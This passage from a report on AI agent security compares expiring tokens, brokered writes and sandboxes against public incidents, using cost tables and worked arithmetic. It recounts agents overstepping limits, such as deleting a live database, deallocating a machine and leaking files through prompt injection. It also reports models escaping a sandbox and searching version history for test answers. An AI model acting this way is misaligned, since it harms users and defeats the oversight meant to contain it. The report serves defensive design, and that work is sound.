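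Codex's sandbox may not work inside a container such as Docker. In that case, OpenAI suggests using the container as the boundary and giving Codex full access within it. This is sensible if the container holds nothing valuable, but OpenAI warns that a malicious project could steal anything inside, including Codex's credentials.

Even when a developer has turned on the sandbox in Claude Code, Claude Code by default runs commands without it if a required program is missing or if Claude Code is running directly on Windows. The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's file tools, local MCP servers and scripts that start automatically run outside it, so a rule that hides a file from shell commands does not hide it from the tool that reads files.

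Exceptions to the sandbox can be wider than they look. Claude may ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. If the user has already written a rule to avoid prompts for that command, the rule also approves the rerun. In the mode that skips permission checks, the rerun needs no approval, and commands inside the sandbox can contact any address the user has not blocked.

Administrators can remove most of these choices. For Claude Code, they can require the sandbox, prevent the program from starting without it, and forbid rerunning commands outside it. OpenAI similarly limits its own staff to Codex's read-only and workspace-write modes, and connecting to an unfamiliar address needs approval. Staff can still run some common commands outside the sandbox without approval, such as those that list pull requests or read a server's logs.

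## The three patterns compared on the same failures

The table applies each of the three patterns to eight failures from the earlier sections. For example, an expiring token would not have stopped Cowork from uploading a user's files to an attacker's account, and a sandbox would not have stopped Azure SRE Agent from shutting down the virtual machine. Nobody has rerun the failures with the patterns in place, so the entries are judgements, and each depends on the assumption or reason given with it.

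| Failure | Expiring authority | Brokered writes | Sandbox by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS: the agent deleted the live database | Prevents it if the token expired after the work on web addresses | Prevents it if only the broker could delete volumes | Prevents it if the sandbox hid the file with the token |
| Drift: an intruder copied customer records with stolen tokens | Reduces it if the intruder could not get new tokens | No effect, because copying needs only read access | No effect, because the intruder used the tokens from other machines |
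| Azure: the agent obtained a sign-in it could renew | No effect, because the agent acted after its token expired | Prevents it if the broker uploaded the code change | Prevents it if GitHub's sign-in address was closed |
| Azure: the agent uploaded a screenshot to an unvetted service | No effect, because the upload did not depend on the agent's token | No effect if the broker handled only the company's own systems | Prevents it if the service's address was closed |
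| Azure: the agent copied a customer's secret into its report and memory | Reduces it if the secret itself was short-lived | Reduces it if the broker recognised the secret | No effect, because the agent had to read the repository |
| Azure: the agent deallocated a machine after three of five checks | No effect, because the agent's permission was valid | Prevents it if the broker ran the checks itself | No effect, because the machine was outside the sandbox |
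| Claude Code: a prompt that an employee pasted in sent out a login file | Reduces it if the file held only short-lived credentials | No effect if the broker did not check outgoing messages | Prevents it if the sandbox hid the file or blocked the address |
| Cowork: hidden instructions sent files to an attacker's account | No effect, because the key belonged to the attacker | Prevents it if the broker checked the receiving account | No effect, because the address was on the approved list |

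If every assumption held, brokered writes and a sandbox would together have prevented six of the eight failures. In the other two, the Drift theft and the copied secret, a working credential was stored where someone else could find it, and expiry would have reduced the harm. The count covers only failures that became public, so it is not an estimate of how often each pattern would help in ordinary use.

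### The less obvious judgements

A sandbox with the usual settings might not have protected PocketOS. Claude Code's and Codex's sandboxes let commands read most of the computer by default, so the agent could still have found the file containing the token. Only the sandbox's network restrictions could then have stopped it, and a developer working on a test system at Railway may well have already allowed connections to Railway. The table therefore assumes that the sandbox hid the file. If the file was in the project folder, the developer would have had to exclude it by name.

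In the first Azure mistake, an expired token helped cause the failure. The agent still had a code change to finish, so it looked for another way to sign in. Engineers who shorten token lifetimes should therefore decide what happens when a token expires during a task. The harness could renew the token itself, or stop the task and tell the user.

Brokered writes would have done little about the Drift theft because the intruder wanted to read data. Even if Salesloft had given Drift read-only tokens and sent every change through a broker, the same customer records would have been exposed. At Cloudflare, a broker might have refused the intruder's request to delete the export job, which would have preserved some evidence of the theft but not prevented it.

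The Cowork entry depends on where one draws the line between a broker and a sandbox. Anthropic's fix, a proxy that checks each request's token, runs inside the virtual machine, so one could call it part of the sandbox. The table counts it as a broker because it checks what a request would do, while the original network rules checked only the request's destination. Counting it as part of the sandbox would move one success from the broker column to the sandbox column, but the two patterns together would still prevent six failures.

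### What each pattern costs

| Cost | Expiring authority | Brokered writes | Sandbox by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Brief, while software renews a token | Milliseconds for a rule, much longer for a person or for writes that wait until the agent exits | Start-up time, longest for a virtual machine |
| Interrupted work | A token may expire halfway through a change | Rules block some legitimate actions | Commands fail when they need a closed file or address |
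| Lost functions | Long unattended jobs, unless something renews the token | Reacting to the result of a write, if writes wait until the agent exits | Some container tools, databases and security monitoring |
| Upkeep | Scopes and lifetimes | Rules for every operation and every new tool | Lists of open folders and addresses |
| New components to trust | The service that issues tokens | The broker, which holds the write credentials | The isolation software and the network proxy |

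Expiring authority is usually the easiest to add, because many services already issue short-lived tokens and software can renew them automatically. But a company that also wants protection against a misled agent has to check each renewal, which brings back some of the delay and interruption.

Brokered writes vary most in how much they interfere with agents' work, because that depends on how strict the rules are. CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on industrial maintenance tasks, while the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked only 0.4% of ordinary tool calls. Strict rules also need more maintenance. GitHub revised its list of write operations and their checks eight times in one month, and a company that writes its own broker would have to do similar work whenever it gives its agents a new tool.

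A sandbox slows developers down whenever a tool does not work inside it, and a developer who turns it off in frustration loses its protection. But a sandbox can also save time. Anthropic publishes a ready-made container for running Claude Code unattended, reasoning that a tight boundary makes it safe to stop requiring approval for each action.

The added components can fail too, as the gateway outside Azure SRE Agent's sandbox and Cowork's original proxy did. A broker that holds write credentials for many systems would be as attractive a target as Salesloft's store of tokens. Giving each system its own broker limits what an intruder can gain by compromising one broker, but requires maintaining several.

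### Ten overeager actions in a thousand tasks

A simple calculation shows how the patterns combine. Suppose an agent performs 1,000 tasks and takes one overeager action in every 100, or ten in all. A checker that misses 17%, the rate Anthropic first reported for auto mode, would let through

10 × 0.17 = 1.7 actions on average.

If the misses are independent, the probability that at least one of the ten actions gets through is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. The miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%, so the average number of actions that get through could be between 0.9 and 3.

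The cost of those actions depends on the sandbox and on whether anyone can undo them. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a permanent loss costs €50,000 and a reversible one costs €100 to repair. Suppose also that the sandbox blocks half of the actions the checker misses, and that a recovery window covers 80% of the rest.

| Protection | Actions that take effect | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
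| None | 10 | €500,000 |
| Checker | 1.7 | €85,000 |
| Checker and sandbox | 0.85 | €42,500 |
| Checker, sandbox and recovery window | 0.85, of which 0.17 are permanent | About €8,600 |

In this example, the recovery window reduces the loss by a larger proportion than the sandbox does, even though it prevents no actions. The result would be different for an agent that handles confidential records, because nobody can undo a disclosure. The sandbox would not reduce the loss at all if every overeager action were a call to an approved service with a valid token.

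Expiry would not affect the ten actions unless some of them depended on a token left over from another job, as the deletion at PocketOS did.

The checker also interrupts legitimate work. If each task takes 50 ordinary tool calls, a 0.4% error rate means 200 wrongly blocked calls in 1,000 tasks. The checker stops 8.3 overeager actions on average, so it wrongly blocks about 24 calls for each one it stops. This is worthwhile if a blocked call wastes a minute and an overeager action costs €50,000, but not if anyone can reverse the action with a click.

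This arithmetic applies better to accidents than to attacks, because an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. After 100 adaptive attempts, the success rate was 5–6%.

### Permitted actions that do harm together

Suppose an agent may copy project files into a shared folder and invite business partners to that folder. In the morning it copies in a confidential price list, and in the afternoon it invites a supplier. Its token is valid, the sandbox allows access to the file service, and a broker that checks each call separately approves both calls. The supplier can now read the price list, although nobody authorised that.

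Such a leak doesn't require an attacker. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) jointly evaluated agents on 12 realistic tasks with harmless requests, in areas such as customer support and office work. One risk they examined was that an agent might not consider who would see the information.

A broker could prevent the leak by checking what the folder contains before it approves the invitation. It would also need to check who has access to the folder before it lets the agent copy the list there, because the agent might invite the supplier first. The broker's own record of the agent's actions would not include a list that a colleague had added by hand, so the broker would have to query the file service each time.

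This makes the broker slower and more complicated, and someone has to label the files and decide which facts matter. Combined information is even harder to handle, because two records that are harmless separately may reveal something confidential together. In its February paper, NIST asked the industry how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user is entitled to see the result.

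Repetition can cause a similar problem. In *AI Agent Write Safety* (2026), Zava, a software engineer, points out that an agent could send many subscription cancellations that are each valid but together go far beyond its task. Zava recommends limiting both the number of changes an agent can make, called a write budget, and how quickly it can make them. For example, a company might allow 20 cancellations per task. A legitimate bulk job would then need an exception, and a budget would not help where a single action does the damage, as at PocketOS.

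### The same effect by another route

A rule attached to one tool leaves open other ways to produce the same effect, as Railway found with its API and Microsoft found with its Azure agent's tools.

Better models may make such gaps more dangerous. Anthropic writes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Its models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test.

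Zava proposes giving each kind of data one owner, a program that makes every change to it. Other programs send the owner a request for a business action, such as `cancelSubscription`, and cannot edit the customer's status in the database directly. The owner applies the same rules whether the request comes from a website, a script or an agent. At Railway, an owner for volumes could have applied the 48-hour window to both the dashboard and the API.

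The owner has to contain all the rules that decide whether a change is valid. For a bank transfer, these cover balances, holds, account status and limits. Moving them out of the programs that now apply them could be a large job for an established company. Staff also need reports and exports, and sending every query for these through the owner may be slow. A separate copy for reading can help, but someone has to manage its permissions and remove records that have been deleted from the original.

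Zava suggests starting inside a single program, with automatic source code checks that stop one part of the program from accessing another part's tables. This takes less work than building a separate service. The checks would not stop an agent that holds the database password, so Zava also suggests denying callers direct access to the database.

A single owner for writes can reject an impossible cancellation, but a cancellation can satisfy every business rule and still have nothing to do with the agent's task. The company therefore also needs a policy that limits the agent's permission to the customers it is working for.

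### Two agents and one limit

Two agents can together exceed a shared limit even when each follows it. Suppose the online shop from the refund example runs two agents that share its daily limit of €200. They have already refunded €80, and each has a request for another €100. If both read the total before either pays, each calculates that its refund will bring the total to €180, which is within the limit, and together they bring it to €280.

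The shared record that Wei and Xiong propose prevents this if each reservation is atomic, meaning that the check and the update form one step that no other agent can interrupt:

1. The first agent asks to reserve €100. The shared record changes from €80 to €180.
2. The second agent asks to reserve €100. This would bring the total to €280, so the record refuses.
3. The first agent pays, and its reservation becomes a completed refund.

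If the first agent crashes after reserving the money, nobody else can use that €100 until the shop releases the reservation. Releasing it automatically after ten minutes would be risky, because the payment may have gone through just before the crash. The shop would first have to check with the payment service whether it did. Wei and Xiong therefore treat duplicate attempts and unknown outcomes as part of authorization.

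Every refund also comes to depend on the shared record. If the record is unavailable, the shop has to stop all refunds or let agents spend without a common limit. A short stop is probably better for refunds, but an agent that shuts off a failing machine may not be able to wait.

### Drills on a Microsoft Foundry agent

*Five Questions, Five Drills* (Wiggers, 2026) tests such limits on a claims-handling agent that uses a model in Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building and running agents. Each of the five drills addresses one question: what the agent can access, what it can influence, where data can go, whether someone can reconstruct its actions, and whether someone can control its costs. Each check reports a pass, a failure or a gap, and records whether the control comes from the platform itself, from Azure components that the customer connects, or from the customer's own code.

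The access drill is most relevant to expiring authority. Wiggers gave the agent permission to read a store of claims but not a salary file kept elsewhere. When asked to open the salary file, the model declined. The drill also included a direct request for the file, which the storage service refused. Wiggers counts only the storage service's refusal as evidence, since the model might comply if prompted differently.

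Next, the drill withdrew the running agent's permission to read the claims and tried a read every ten seconds. Six reads still succeeded, and the service denied access only after 60 seconds. This is within the delays Microsoft documents, which are up to ten minutes for role changes and around 24 hours for some changes made through groups. A single run does not establish a typical delay, but even one minute is much longer than the nine seconds the PocketOS deletion took.

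An operator who discovers a misbehaving agent therefore cannot rely on withdrawing its permission. Wiggers concluded that stopping an agent immediately requires a control in the path of its requests, and built one into a gateway between the agent and the model. The operator adds the agent to a list, and the gateway refuses the agent's next request.

Without the model, the agent cannot choose another action. But a script it has already started does not need the model and could keep reading claims until the storage service applies the change. Stopping everything at once would require a similar switch in front of the storage service.

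The gateway also limits the text the agent exchanges with the model to 10,000 tokens a minute for the agent and 25,000 an hour for each task. It takes the agent's identity from a signed credential, but the task's label from the software that runs the agent. If the agent could change that label, it could start a new hourly allowance whenever it used one up, and only the per-minute limit would still hold.

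Withdrawing access can take time in Okta's identity management software, as it does in Azure. To use Okta's manual kill switch for AI agents, an administrator has to disable the agent's record, its linked application and its authorization server. The agent then cannot get new tokens, but its existing ones keep working until they expire, unless the administrator revokes them as well.

### What official guidance asks for

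The most detailed public guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), recommends all three patterns without ranking them. Australia's cyber security centre wrote it with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

They ask organisations to replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when a job is complete, and to issue credentials for high-impact actions just in time. They want a central policy component to check identity and authorization at every request. In one hypothetical case, an attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to a customer support agent. The organisation checked the agent's permissions only at start-up, so the attacker can use the agent to reach customers' accounts.

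The agencies also recommend isolating agents, keeping high-risk agents apart from others, and denying agents write access to logs. In another of their examples, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because it has write access to the whole file system. The agencies advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. System designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need such approval.

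The six agencies recommend several overlapping controls rather than a single pattern, so that no one failure exposes the whole system. Their strictest advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive information. Companies that already use agents to restart live servers or answer support requests containing customers' passwords have gone further than the agencies advise.

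NIST's narrower project covers identity and authorization, so it bears mainly on expiring and brokered authority. The standards it is considering deal with signing in, issuing permissions and identifying software, and none describes a sandbox. NIST plans to start with agents inside organisations and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. It did ask which controls can limit the damage after a successful prompt injection, and sandboxing would help limit that damage.

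The project has produced little that could settle what to prioritise. In September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed in October as the second post in a NIST series on agent identity, authentication and authorization.

OWASP, known for its lists of common software security risks, publishes a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list it only as further reading. They recommend OWASP's work and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, for planning defences, but warn that existing frameworks concentrate on language models and may miss attacks unique to agents.

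Some companies want NIST to treat the patterns as one design. In its response to the February paper, Project Navi proposed three separate containers for agents that develop software. The first holds the untrusted agent, the second a broker, and the third a program with the privileges to carry out approved work. The agent's authority would come from a "capability lease", and a person would give informed consent where necessary. The design shows that the patterns can fit together, but it doesn't measure how well they work.

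### Which pattern comes first

Anthropic advises developers to design containment first and then steer the model's behaviour. Its main evidence is the two Claude data leaks, in which the model had no reason to suspect the instructions. Wei and Xiong instead argue that authorization, "not model alignment, is the control plane for agentic AI".

These positions are similar. Both hold that a well-behaved model is not enough, and neither compares a sandbox with authorization at the service. Anthropic also recommends limiting what tools can do, and notes that a company can deploy an agent much more widely if the agent can only read a database. Wei and Xiong mapped 55 recent systems onto their model and found none that covered every part of it.

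Zava argues more directly for authorization at the service. Separating an agent's software, sandbox and history makes each easier to restart, but restarting them does not restore customer records the agent has changed. Zava cites Replit's coding agent, which deleted live data in July 2025 despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. Zava would limit an agent's credentials by operation, resource and environment, keep backups outside the agent's authority, and practise restoring them.

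The table of failures partly supports both views. A sandbox works best when the harm starts with a file on the agent's machine or a connection to an unknown address, as with the pasted prompt and the screenshot. It would not have prevented the virtual machine failure, because the agent sent a permitted command to a permitted service, and only a check on the command itself could have stopped that.

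The right order for adopting the three patterns therefore depends on what the agent can do. An agent that only issues refunds through a fixed tool has no command line and few files an attacker could steal, so its owner should start with the refund rules and the shared limit. A coding agent on a developer's laptop needs the sandbox first, because it can run any program and read the developer's credentials.

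Many agents both run code and change live records. For them, authorization at the service may prevent the worst losses, but it depends on the sandbox. If the agent can find an administrator's token on the disk, it can send its request straight to the service, bypassing the broker. Engineers should therefore move the write credentials out of the agent's reach before deciding which changes the broker will make.
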